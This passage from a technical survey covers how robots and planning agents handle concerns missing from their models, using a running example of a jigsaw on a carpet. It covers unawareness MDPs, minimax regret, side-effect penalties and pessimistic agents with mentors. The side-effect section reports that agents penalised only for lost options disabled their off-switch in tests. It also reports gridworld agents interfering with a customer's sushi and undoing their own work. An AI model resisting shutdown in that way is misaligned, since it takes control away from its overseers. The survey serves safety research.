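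- a₀, an explore action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.
- D(j, t), the probability that a₀ reveals a new action when j remain undiscovered and the last t − 1 attempts have failed.
- R⁺ and R⁻, the rewards for exploring with and without success.

How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out places as they go, so each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last and D rises. Someone looking for a proof grows more doubtful that one exists as attempts fail, so D falls. If the agent tests possibilities at random, D stays constant.

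To act near-optimally, the agent must get an average reward close to the best possible in the true MDP, with high probability. Whether it can learn to do so depends on the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts, where D(1, t) is the chance of finding the last missing action. If each D(1, t) is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Suppose D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The probability of having found nothing after t attempts is then

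(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which never falls to 1/2. The result holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it pays.

If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX succeeds. URMAX assumes that any action it has not yet tried often enough pays the maximum reward, so its plans lead it to try such actions. It also explores each state K₀ times before giving up there. K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which

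D(1, 1) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the chance that K₀ attempts all miss an existing action is at most δ/4N. With ten states and δ = 0.05, the sum has to reach 6.68:

| D(1, t) | Sum over all attempts | K₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Infinite | 67 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | About 1,220 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | No number is enough |

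According to Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, the condition for learning in polynomial time is that the sum over the first T attempts is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. The middle row of the table just meets this condition. If the sum grows only like ln(ln T), the agent can still learn, but it may need time exponential in 1/δ. Rong and colleagues conclude that engineers should design the actions themselves when discovery is this unlikely.

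### A simulated robot learns to walk

Rong and colleagues treat a robot as unaware of which movements are useful. A useful movement changes the robot's state without damaging it or making it lose control. They simulated a humanoid with 20 joint motors that had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away. Each action lasted about half a second and consisted of four joint settings in sequence. The robot either tried actions at random or used hints from a human expert, such as a sequence of leg movements that resembles walking.

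| Search | Possible actions | Useful actions found in 24 hours | Best average progress per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two positions per leg joint | 16.8 million | 131 | 0.043 m |
| Random, three positions per leg joint | 282 billion | 89 | 0.068 m |
| With an expert's hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 0.084 m |

Across the three runs, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the fastest one went backwards. A baseline that strung random actions together never got further than 0.34 metres before falling. Each search ran only once, so the differences between rows could be partly luck.

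Rong and colleagues also prove that if a good teacher keeps D(1, t) above some fixed positive number, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones, which can save a great deal of time. But when the expert gave bad hints, the robot did worse than with random search.

### How a missing concern differs from a missing action

An agent that discovers an action can try it and observe the reward. It can't learn about a concern this way, because the robot would still record a reward of 10 for driving over the jigsaw. Only the person could tell it that the true reward was −10.

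Halpern and colleagues regard missing states as a minor difficulty, since an agent that reaches an unfamiliar state can learn about it by standard methods. This requires the agent to recognise that the state is unfamiliar. For example, a robot whose map marks an area as flat floor has no reason to treat a carpet with a jigsaw on it there as new.

URMAX's optimism also causes trouble when the robot doesn't know what a person cares about. Assuming that unknown actions are good and trying them makes sense because the agent can ignore a new action, so adding one can't lower the best achievable reward. But a concern is usually a reason against something the robot was about to do. If the robot were optimistic about concerns too, it would drive over the jigsaw to find out whether the person minds.

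The discovery probability is still useful if the robot explores by asking an open question, such as "Is there anything else I should avoid?" D(1, t) is then the chance that the person thinks of the jigsaw the t-th time the robot asks, if she hasn't thought of it before. If she tends to repeat her first answer, D may fall so quickly that its sum over t is finite. The robot could then ask forever and might never hear about the jigsaw.

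### A person draws the missing region

The person can also volunteer the missing piece. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, describe a drone that hunts for a moving target with help from someone watching security cameras. Its map lacks many landmarks. The person can draw one on the map at any time and label it, for example "Pond". The system then changes the POMDP as follows:

1. It reduces the drawing to a simple polygon. In one example, 661 points become four corners.
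2. It builds an observation model for the polygon, which gives the probability that the person would describe a target at each position as near the pond, or north, south, east or west of it.
3. It adds questions such as "Is the target south of the pond?" to the drone's actions. The drone can combine any question with any movement. A question has a reward of −1, and catching the target has a reward of 100.
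4. It replans with POMCP, an online planner that simulates many possible futures from the current belief.

POMCP needs only a simulator of the current model, so after each drawing it can solve the changed POMDP. The drone keeps its belief about the target because a drawing adds observations and actions but no states.

In 250 simulated searches with a ten-minute limit, the drone caught the target 82% of the time with a simulated helper and 63% without one. Burks and colleagues then tested it with 36 people and a 15-minute limit. The drone caught the target in 77.8% of runs when people could only answer its questions, 88.9% when they could only volunteer information, and 97.2% when they could do both. On its own, it caught the target in 47.5% of 40 runs.

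More drawings did not always help. Each one adds five questions, so 14 drawings multiply the number of combined actions by 71, and the planner has to spread its simulations among these actions. Three of the four runs with the most drawings failed.

In the jigsaw household, the person could outline the jigsaw on the robot's map. The robot also needs a new reward, but Burks and colleagues changed only the questions and the observation model. They expect the same planner to handle a changing reward function but didn't test this.

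One participant deliberately gave the drone false information about the target to draw it away from a town it kept drifting towards. People could tell the drone only about the target, so the participant had no direct way to tell it where to fly. A robot that lets people describe objects but not tell it which areas to avoid encourages the same workaround.

### Finding the feature behind a person's feedback

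Sometimes the person approves or refuses without explaining why. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use her answers to identify which feature she is considering. Their robot is a competence-aware system, meaning it plans how much to involve a person as well as what to do. For each action, it can hand over to her, ask for her approval, act while she supervises, or act alone. Its model includes a feedback profile, λ, which estimates how likely she is to approve, disapprove, override the robot or give no signal in each situation.

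The method assumes that she responds consistently, apart from occasional noise. If she approves the robot's opening a closed door half the time and refuses the other half, the model is probably missing something, such as whether the door is heavy. The robot then takes these steps:

1. Find a state and action that it has encountered at least m times, where no response has an estimated probability above 1 − δ.
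2. Rank the sensor features that its model doesn't yet use by how strongly they correlate with her responses there.
3. Refit λ with each of the top k candidates on part of the data, and compare the predictions on the rest.
4. Add the best candidate to the state if it improves accuracy by at least α and doesn't make any other state unpredictable.

Basich and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot delivering parcels around a campus. Its model began with the traffic at each crossing and whether each door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at crossings, door size and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling, and 5% of her responses were random. The robot found the features that mattered, despite decoys such as door colours that matched door sizes in one building. When its routes varied, it eventually chose the best level of human involvement in nearly every state.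 A robot that couldn't add features improved by only a few percentage points.

When the route was always the same, the robot used only one crossing. Visibility never varied there, so the robot never learned that it mattered. A jigsaw that lay on the carpet every day would cause the same problem. The person would refuse every crossing, so the robot would see no variation to investigate. It would still expect a refusal after she had put the jigsaw away.

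Basich and colleagues report a δ of 0.95, under which a state would count as unpredictable only if every response had a probability of at most 0.05. That is impossible with four responses, whose probabilities must sum to 1. They may have meant a required confidence of 0.95, so anyone building this will need to choose their own value of δ.

The method also requires the robot's sensors to already measure the missing feature. If its camera software can't detect jigsaws, the robot has nothing to correlate with her refusals. Nor does the robot learn a reward. It predicts where she will refuse, but not how much she would mind if it went ahead. That may be enough while she is there to refuse.

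### Inventing a feature to explain a demonstration

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) lets a robot invent a feature that it can't sense. The robot has a deterministic model in which each action has preconditions and effects. It knows all the actions, but its model lacks some features. A teacher who knows the complete model demonstrates the best way to do some tasks.

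Suppose the teacher packs three items into two boxes because nothing may go on top of a fragile item. The robot's model has no feature for fragility, so it allows a shorter plan that stacks everything in one box. A perfectly rational teacher would have used the shorter plan if it worked, so the robot infers that its model is incomplete. It then searches for the smallest set of new preconditions and effects under which every demonstration achieves its goal, contains no unnecessary step and is as short as any other plan for that goal.

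Several models usually pass this test. The robot gives each one a weight and looks for the single plan most likely to succeed across all of them.

In the jigsaw household, suppose the person carries a box through the hall in eight steps when the robot's model contains a five-step plan across the carpet. The smallest repair to the model gives "cross the carpet" a new precondition that doesn't currently hold, which makes the hall the shortest route. The robot would make the same repair if she had gone through the hall to pick up the post. It also has no sensor for the feature it invented, so it can't tell tomorrow whether the carpet is safe to cross. And a precondition rules out crossing altogether, even if the person would accept some risk to the jigsaw in an emergency.

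Sharma and colleagues tested the method on planning benchmarks from which they had deleted one to three features. Plans made with the incomplete models always failed, while those made with the repaired models always succeeded and were on average at most 1.25 steps longer than the best plan. The perfect success rate is partly by design, because each problem came with enough demonstrations (two to six) for the plans to succeed.

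With one feature missing, the faster versions of the search took between half a second and about three minutes. With three missing, the only version that finished on the rover benchmark took about seven hours and examined 1.2 million models. That version handles one demonstration at a time and may settle on a wrong model early, so it doesn't always find the right one.

### Hypotheses from a language model

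A language model can propose additions to the planning model that already have a meaning. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* presents HUME, a system in which each proposal is a hypothesis that an object exists, that it has some property or that an action has some effect. Each hypothesis comes with the change it would make to the planning model and the conditions under which the robot could check it. For example, the robot can check "there may be a plate in the fridge" when it is at the open fridge. HUME treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown and does not assign it a probability.

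1. The robot compares its instruction with its model and lists the objects and properties that the model lacks.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses that would fill the gaps.
3. A planner makes a plan that includes checks, assuming that each check will succeed. A large penalty on any action that relies on an unchecked hypothesis pushes the checks to the front of the plan.
4. The robot carries out the plan, using object detectors and a vision-language model for the checks. A confirmed hypothesis goes into the model. If a check fails, the language model proposes an alternative and the robot replans.

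In a test of this approach in a real home, a mobile robot was asked for a zero-sugar drink. It guessed there would be one in the fridge, picked up a can there and saw that it was the wrong kind. It then found the right one on the kitchen island. In a separate demonstration, another robot guessed that a microwave button added ten seconds, saw that it added five and corrected its model. In both the simulated and the real tasks, planners that treated hypotheses as uncertain did better than planners that treated them as facts.

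HUME can add only what the instruction mentions. "Take the box to the study" refers to nothing that the robot's model lacks, so the language model would not propose adding a jigsaw. "Take the box to the study without disturbing anything on the floor" might work, but a person who thinks to say that has already identified much of what the model is missing.

Assuming that checks will succeed also makes sense only for hypotheses the plan depends on. The robot can't fetch a plate unless there is one, so its plan has to include looking for one. But the delivery plan works whether or not there is a jigsaw, so it doesn't need to include a check for one. To cover concerns, an engineer would have to reverse the first step by having the language model list what each planned action might damage. The planner would then penalise the action until the robot had checked for those things.

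### A set of goals that can grow

Open-universe assistance games come close to giving unanticipated concerns a component of their own. Ma and colleagues replace the single, fixed θ of an ordinary assistance game with a set that changes during the interaction. Their tuple is ⟨{S, Θ}, {A_H, A_R}, T, r, γ⟩, and its parts work as follows:

- The state at time t is (s_t, {θ_t¹, θ_t², …}), an environment state together with the person's current goals. The number of goals can change at every step.
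- Θ is the space that goals come from. Here it contains anything that a sentence can express, so nobody has to list its members.
- A_H and A_R are the person's actions, including what she says, and the robot's.
- T gives the probabilities of the next environment state and the next set of goals.
- r depends on the whole set of goals. Ma and colleagues define it as the number of current goals that are satisfied.

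This model has two decision makers, like any assistance game. It also differs from a standard POMDP in that the hidden part of the state is a set of unknown size, so nobody can list the states in advance.

Ma and colleagues consider exact inference intractable. Their solver, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model instead, and they claim no guarantee that it is optimal or converges. After each round of conversation it does the following:

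1. Propose new sets of goals and revise old ones, including goals that the person has implied but not stated.
2. Remove sets that have become unlikely.
3. Compare the remaining sets in pairs and judge which is more likely, given the conversation. The more likely set gets two wins and the other two losses. In a tie, both get one win if they are both likely, or one loss if they are both unlikely.
4. Score each set by wins / (wins + losses), which is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard model of an unknown success rate.
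5. Act on the sets with a high mean and low variance, and consider talking to the person about the others.

Suppose the person says "Careful in there" and the robot compares three sets of goals: "deliver the box", "deliver the box and keep off the jigsaw" and "deliver the box and keep quiet". If the jigsaw set beats both of the others and the quiet set beats the plain one, the jigsaw set scores 1, the quiet set 0.5 and the plain set 0. The jigsaw set would score 1 even if it were only slightly more plausible than each of the others, so the scores rank the sets but don't give the probability that she minds about the jigsaw.

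The reward has a similar limitation. Going through the hall satisfies both "deliver the box" and "keep off the jigsaw", so it earns 2. If a chair blocks the hall, driving over the jigsaw and not delivering the box each earn 1, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. A different r could weight the goals, but someone would have to supply the weights.

In principle, T could include the probability that the person will mention a concern nobody has thought of yet. GOOD doesn't estimate this probability. It proposes goals from the conversation so far, so it covers a concern the person hasn't stated or hinted at only if the language model happens to propose it.

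### Adding the jigsaw to the model

Return to the robot that considers only "wants speed" and "wants quiet", and has seen the person go through the hall three times. She now outlines the jigsaw on its map. The software has to update the model:

1. Split the state "flat floor" into "bare carpet" and "carpet with jigsaw". Her drawing makes the second one certain for today. The transition probabilities need to cover how long a jigsaw usually stays out and what the robot's wheels do to it.
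2. Add a preference, "minds the jigsaw", under which the short route is worth −10 and the long route 7.
3. Give the new preference a prior probability, say 0.01, and scale down the others to make room.
4. Recalculate the belief from the recorded observations.
5. Plan again from the new belief.

The fourth step is easy to miss. The robot's old belief, 0.24 for speed and 0.76 for quiet, already takes the three detours into account, but the robot has not yet weighed the new preference against that evidence. If the software just added "minds the jigsaw" with probability 0.01, the robot would still drive across. The old belief was a sufficient statistic only for the old model, so the robot needs to keep a record of what it saw.

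Starting again with probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the robot multiplies each by the probability of three detours. For the new preference this gives 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0100. For the two old ones together it gives 0.99 × 0.0128 ≈ 0.0126. The belief that she minds is therefore

0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0126) ≈ 0.44.

The short route is now worth about 0.7 and the hall is worth 7, so the robot goes through the hall. Asking her was pointless in the old model, but it would now raise the robot's expected reward by about 1.2 if her answer is reliable, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

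### Choosing a prior for something new

The 0.01 in this example is made up, and no general method exists among these formalisms for choosing it. How much it matters depends on how much evidence the robot has on record:

| Detours on record | Smallest prior that sends the robot through the hall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0017 |

Even a sceptical engineer would probably pick a prior large enough to protect the jigsaw after three detours. But the table relies on the assumptions that the detours are independent evidence and that the jigsaw is the only new explanation.

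The second assumption is the more serious one. A language model asked to explain three detours will produce explanations that fit them, such as "she minds the jigsaw", "she collects the post on the way" and "the carpet is wet". Each explanation gives the detours a probability close to 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities where the engineer set them. Suppose the robot considers the jigsaw and the post, and the short route is best if the reason is the post. If both have a prior of 0.01, each has a posterior of about 0.31 and the robot goes through the hall. If the jigsaw's prior is 0.001 instead, its posterior is 0.04, the short route is worth about 8.7, and the robot drives over the jigsaw.

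If every possibility gets the same prior, the result depends on how the engineer divides up the possibilities. With the two entries "minds" and "does not mind", the prior that she minds is 1/2. If the engineer splits "minds" into "minds wheels on the jigsaw" and "minds the robot coming near it", that prior rises to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about her.

The methods above deal with the problem in different ways:

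| Method | How it treats a new entry | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HARPS | Adds no states or preferences, so it needs no prior | Concerns, unless somebody extends it to rewards |
| Competence-aware systems | Estimate the person's responses from how often she has given each one | Concerns she has not yet reacted to |
| Domain concretization | Weights each repaired model by how many combinations of starting facts make it fit, and treats the possible starting facts as equally likely | Any sense that some repairs are more plausible than others |
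| HUME | Marks it "unknown" until the robot checks it | Degrees of risk |
| GOOD | Scores it by comparison with the other candidates | How likely it is in absolute terms |

HUME does not use probabilities, because language models do not yet give reliably calibrated ones for the facts they propose. The paper acknowledges that this can make the robot too optimistic when the risks are high.

The robot also needs a figure for how bad the new outcome is. If driving over the jigsaw were worth −1 instead of −10, the robot would avoid it only when its belief that she minds exceeded 0.22, compared with 0.12 before. An engineer who can't justify a particular prior or penalty can still calculate which values lead to which plan, as in the table of detours. If the robot would take the hall under every reasonable value, the choice among those values doesn't affect the plan.

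## Planning cautiously while a concern is unknown

An engineer who cannot justify a prior for "minds the jigsaw" can still choose a plan, because some ways of comparing plans don't need one. The robot can also limit how much it changes in the house, or plan for the worst model that its evidence hasn't ruled out. Most research on these ideas uses MDPs, in which the robot sees the whole state. In a POMDP, the engineer can average each plan's value over the belief about the hidden state, as before, and be cautious only about what the person wants.

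### Minimax regret

A plan's regret under a given reward function is how much worse it does than the best plan for that function. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) defines minimax regret in three steps. Let V_r(π) be the value of plan π under reward function r, and let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions the engineer can't rule out.

1. Regret(π, r) = max_π′ V_r(π′) − V_r(π)
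2. MaxRegret(π) = the largest Regret(π, r) over all r in 𝓡
3. The robot chooses the plan with the smallest MaxRegret.

In the jigsaw household, 𝓡 has two members:

| Route | Regret if she does not mind | Regret if she minds | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Long | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The robot goes around. Whatever the person turns out to want, the robot does at most 3 worse than one that already knew this. Unlike the POMDP with θ in its state, this calculation uses no prior over θ.

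A robot that minimises its worst-case regret ignores the prior, so it can choose a route with a lower average reward. If the person minds with probability 0.01, the short route averages 9.8 per delivery, 2.8 more than the detour, but the robot still takes the detour.

The engineer also has to decide what belongs in 𝓡, and an outlandish entry counts as much as a sensible one. Suppose someone adds "cannot bear the robot in the hall", which makes the long route worth −20 and leaves the short one at 10. The long route's worst regret rises to 30 while the short route's stays at 17, so the robot takes the short route and drives over the jigsaw.

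Randomising can lower the worst-case expected regret further. If the robot crosses with probability q, its expected regret is 17q if she minds and 3(1 − q) if she doesn't. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.15, where both are 2.55. Regan and Boutilier's formulation allows random plans, so their method would send the robot over the jigsaw on about 15% of deliveries. An engineer who doesn't want that has to restrict the search to deterministic plans.

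An older criterion, maximin, picks the plan whose worst value is highest. It agrees about the jigsaw but can be far more timid. Suppose the carpet is closed, and the person may or may not be napping beside the hall:

| Plan | She is awake | She is napping | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the hall | 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave the box where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Maximin leaves the box where it is, to avoid a loss of 1. Minimax regret delivers it.

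Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. Regan and Boutilier solve it as a game against an adversary who picks the reward function. One program finds the plan with the lowest maximum regret over the reward functions considered so far, and another finds the reward function that gives this plan the most regret. The two alternate until the second program finds no reward function that gives the plan more regret. The second program has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method works only for small MDPs. A relaxed version ran much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

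The adversary has to keep to one reward function throughout. If a robot crosses the carpet on its first delivery and goes around it on its second, its worst regret is 17 when her preference is the same both times. If the adversary may change her preference in between, the worst regret is 20, because she minds the first time and not the second. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) lets both the costs and the transition probabilities be uncertain. Its step-by-step algorithm is exact when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. When they are linked, as a person's preferences usually are, exact solutions are intractable, so the algorithm lets the adversary switch only every n steps. A larger n gives a better plan but takes longer to compute.

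### Asking only where the answer matters

Regret can also be used to choose which questions to ask. In Regan and Boutilier's method, the engineer gives only an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. The robot then asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint between its bounds. Suppose the reward for driving over the jigsaw is between −10 and 10. The robot asks whether it is at least 0. If she says no, the hall is best for every remaining reward. If she says yes, crossing still has a worst regret of 7 and the hall has 3, so the robot asks whether the reward is at least 5. A second yes lowers the worst regret of crossing to 2, below the hall's 3, so the robot crosses.

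People find such numbers hard to give. Regan and Boutilier suggest turning each question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

To choose the next question, the robot multiplies the gap between the bounds for each state and action by how often its own plan, or the adversary's, would use that action in that state. Actions that neither plan uses can't affect the regret. In tests on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the robot reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had then found the best plan, even though the bounds were still 67.8% as wide in total as at the start. In a simulated problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, it asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards. Both tests used simulated answers without mistakes.

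Both examples above assume that somebody thought to put the jigsaw on the list. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, ask for less. The engineer lists the features of the house, such as the state of each door, box and carpet, and sorts them into three groups:

- free features, which the robot may change
- locked features, which it must never change
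- unknown features, about which nobody has told it anything

The robot treats unknown features as locked. It finds its plan with a linear program over x(s, a), the discounted number of times it expects to take action a in state s. The program maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and sets x(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Someone has to specify that the jigsaw exists and that a robot can disturb it, but not that it matters.

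The resulting plan may be slow, so the robot can ask about up to k unknown features. To find the ones that could matter, it first computes the best plan for different combinations of locked features and keeps only the features that some best plan would change. In an office example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. The method rules out asking about one box and one door at the far side of the office.

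The robot then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, measured against the best question it could have asked instead. Suppose the robot may ask about one feature. The short route disturbs the jigsaw and is worth 10, the hall route pushes some shoes aside and is worth 7, and a route through the kitchen changes nothing and is worth 2. If the robot asks about the jigsaw, the worst case is that the jigsaw is locked and the shoes were free, a regret of 7 − 2 = 5. If it asks about the shoes, the worst case is that the shoes are locked and the jigsaw was free, a regret of 10 − 2 = 8, so it asks about the jigsaw.

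Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 simulated 6 × 6 rooms with ten carpets each. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The number of plans to compute can double with each relevant feature, which would be a problem in a whole house.

### Penalising lost options

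Sorting features by hand takes work, and a general penalty on side effects, meaning changes that the task neither requires nor mentions, would avoid it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot this reward at each step:

r(s_t, a_t) − λ d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state falls short of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot asked for an omelette has to break eggs, and it will if the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

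Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the robot has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The term reach(s; x) is 1 if the robot can certainly get from s to x, and 0 if it can't. With discounting, the term is smaller for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose the state consists of the robot's position and whether the jigsaw is intact or scattered, and the robot can't put a jigsaw together. Once it scatters the jigsaw, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which the jigsaw is intact, so d = 0.5. If the robot incurs the penalty once, the short route is worth 10 − 0.5λ, and the robot goes round when λ is above 6, even though nobody has told it that anyone likes jigsaws.

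A cruder measure depends only on whether the robot could return to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, and in one test it failed to stop the robot from pushing a box permanently into a corner. Relative reachability passed that test, but each additional broken vase adds much less to its penalty. If each vase is either whole or broken, breaking the first makes half of the states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth.

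Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, and the robot learns Q_i(s, a), the best total it could still achieve on R_i after taking action a. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalised reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

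The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

The absolute value penalizes the robot for gaining abilities as well as losing them. This matters when someone tries to switch the robot off. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises every Q_i, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, robots penalized only for losses relative to an inaction baseline did disable the switch. But a penalty on gains also discourages improvements.

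### Choosing a baseline

The choice of s′ affects behaviour as much as the measure does:

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | It stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had done nothing since it began | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the robot had skipped its last action | It overlooks delayed effects, unless it simulates what follows |

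Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world for each of the first two failures. In a simulated sushi restaurant, robots with the starting-state baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. At home, such a robot might try to stop the person from packing her jigsaw away. In the second world, a robot earned a reward for keeping a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

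The stepwise baseline avoided both failures in these tests. It still depends on what "doing nothing" means. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a robot driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ separately for each world, using a score that reflected the designer's true preferences. An engineer who doesn't know the concern has no such score. Turner and colleagues' robot never reached its goal when λ was above 1, because the goal was worth 1 but reaching it ended the episode and removed all the robot's other options, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does its job. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026)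 instead raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it otherwise. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but someone has to notice each harm.

Both penalties also measure what the robot can do, which isn't always what the person can do. If it leaves the box in the study doorway, it can move the box again and has lost almost nothing, but she can't get in. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for other people's prospects when the robot finishes in state s′:

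α Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a guess at how well someone could do from a given state, P(V) is its probability, and α sets how much weight the robot gives these guesses. Replacing V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)) removes the reward for leaving people better off than they were in the starting state s₀, so the robot has no incentive to improve their lives unasked. The guesses require a distribution over what people may want to do, and specifying it brings back some of the work that the penalties were meant to save.

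### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A penalty on change treats every change alike, including those that people want. The robot can get some evidence about which changes people want from the room it enters, because people have lived there. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an inference problem. They assume that a Boltzmann-rational person acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and they look for the preference that makes the observed room most probable:

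p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history, s₀ | θ)

The sum runs over every history that could have ended in the present state s₀. The algorithm uses gradient ascent on this probability with respect to θ, with a prior that keeps the weights small. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

The jigsaw shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the robot's prior probability that the person minds is only 0.05, low enough that it would cross the carpet. It finds the jigsaw intact and knows that she has walked to the study once since laying it out. Crossing the carpet would have scattered the pieces. With β = 0.5, the jigsaw stays intact through one trip with probability 0.9998 if she minds and 0.18 if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she minds rises to 0.22. This is above the threshold of 0.15, so the robot goes round. If the jigsaw were still intact after three trips, none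 of which the robot saw, the belief would be 0.90.

Shah and colleagues compared four robots in simulated rooms:

| Room | Specified reward only | Penalty on any deviation | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
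| Train that needs a battery, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the person's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any deviation immediately broke the toy train to keep it from moving. In the battery rooms, both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. The inferring robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, and concluded that the person was willing to use up a battery to run the train.

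In the last row, the method fails because the person's route had never taken her near the vase. The robot therefore learned nothing from finding it intact, and broke it. The same would happen in the jigsaw household if she always worked in the kitchen and never walked to the study. However, the robot avoided the far vase when it did not know where she had started, because some possible starting points would have led her past it.

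The method is also sensitive to T, the length of history the robot assumes. If T is too short, the robot learns little. If T is too long, it still learns what to avoid, since an intact vase is stronger evidence after more time, but it misjudges tasks. For example, two apples in a basket after a hundred steps suggest that the person doesn't care about collecting apples. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how the world works and that the features are written by hand, which they call unrealistic. They also question whether a robot should act on inferred tasks at all, since it might collect apples when the person has asked for something else.

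### Acting on the worst model still plausible

The methods so far need a list of rewards, features or states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start instead from a very large set of world-models, each a program that predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened. Their agent also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. At each step the agent does the following:

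1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. (This β has nothing to do with rationality.)
3. It finds the plan whose worst value across these models is highest.
4. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If the estimate beats the plan from step 3 by more than a random margin, or if that plan's worst value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

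Suppose the robot gives probability 0.90 to a model in which the carpet is safe, 0.06 to one in which crossing is worth −10, and 0.04 to others. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and crosses. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two and goes around it. A robot that averaged over these two models would cross.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event. The argument uses a twin of the true world. The twin behaves identically until the event E happens, after which every reward is zero. No evidence can separate the two worlds before E occurs, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. As long as the twin is among the models in step 2, any plan that causes E has a worst value of zero. The agent then finds a better plan or hands over to the mentor. The probability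 that it never causes E first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the twin.

Under this bound, if w is 0.001 and the engineer wants 95% assurance, 1 − β can be at most 0.00005, so the agent has to consider models that cover 99.995% of its belief. Rarer kinds of event have twins with smaller priors, so they require even more pessimism. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led operation beforehand would improve the bound by concentrating belief on the true world and its twins.

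They also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance of handing over falls to zero. All of this rests on strong assumptions:

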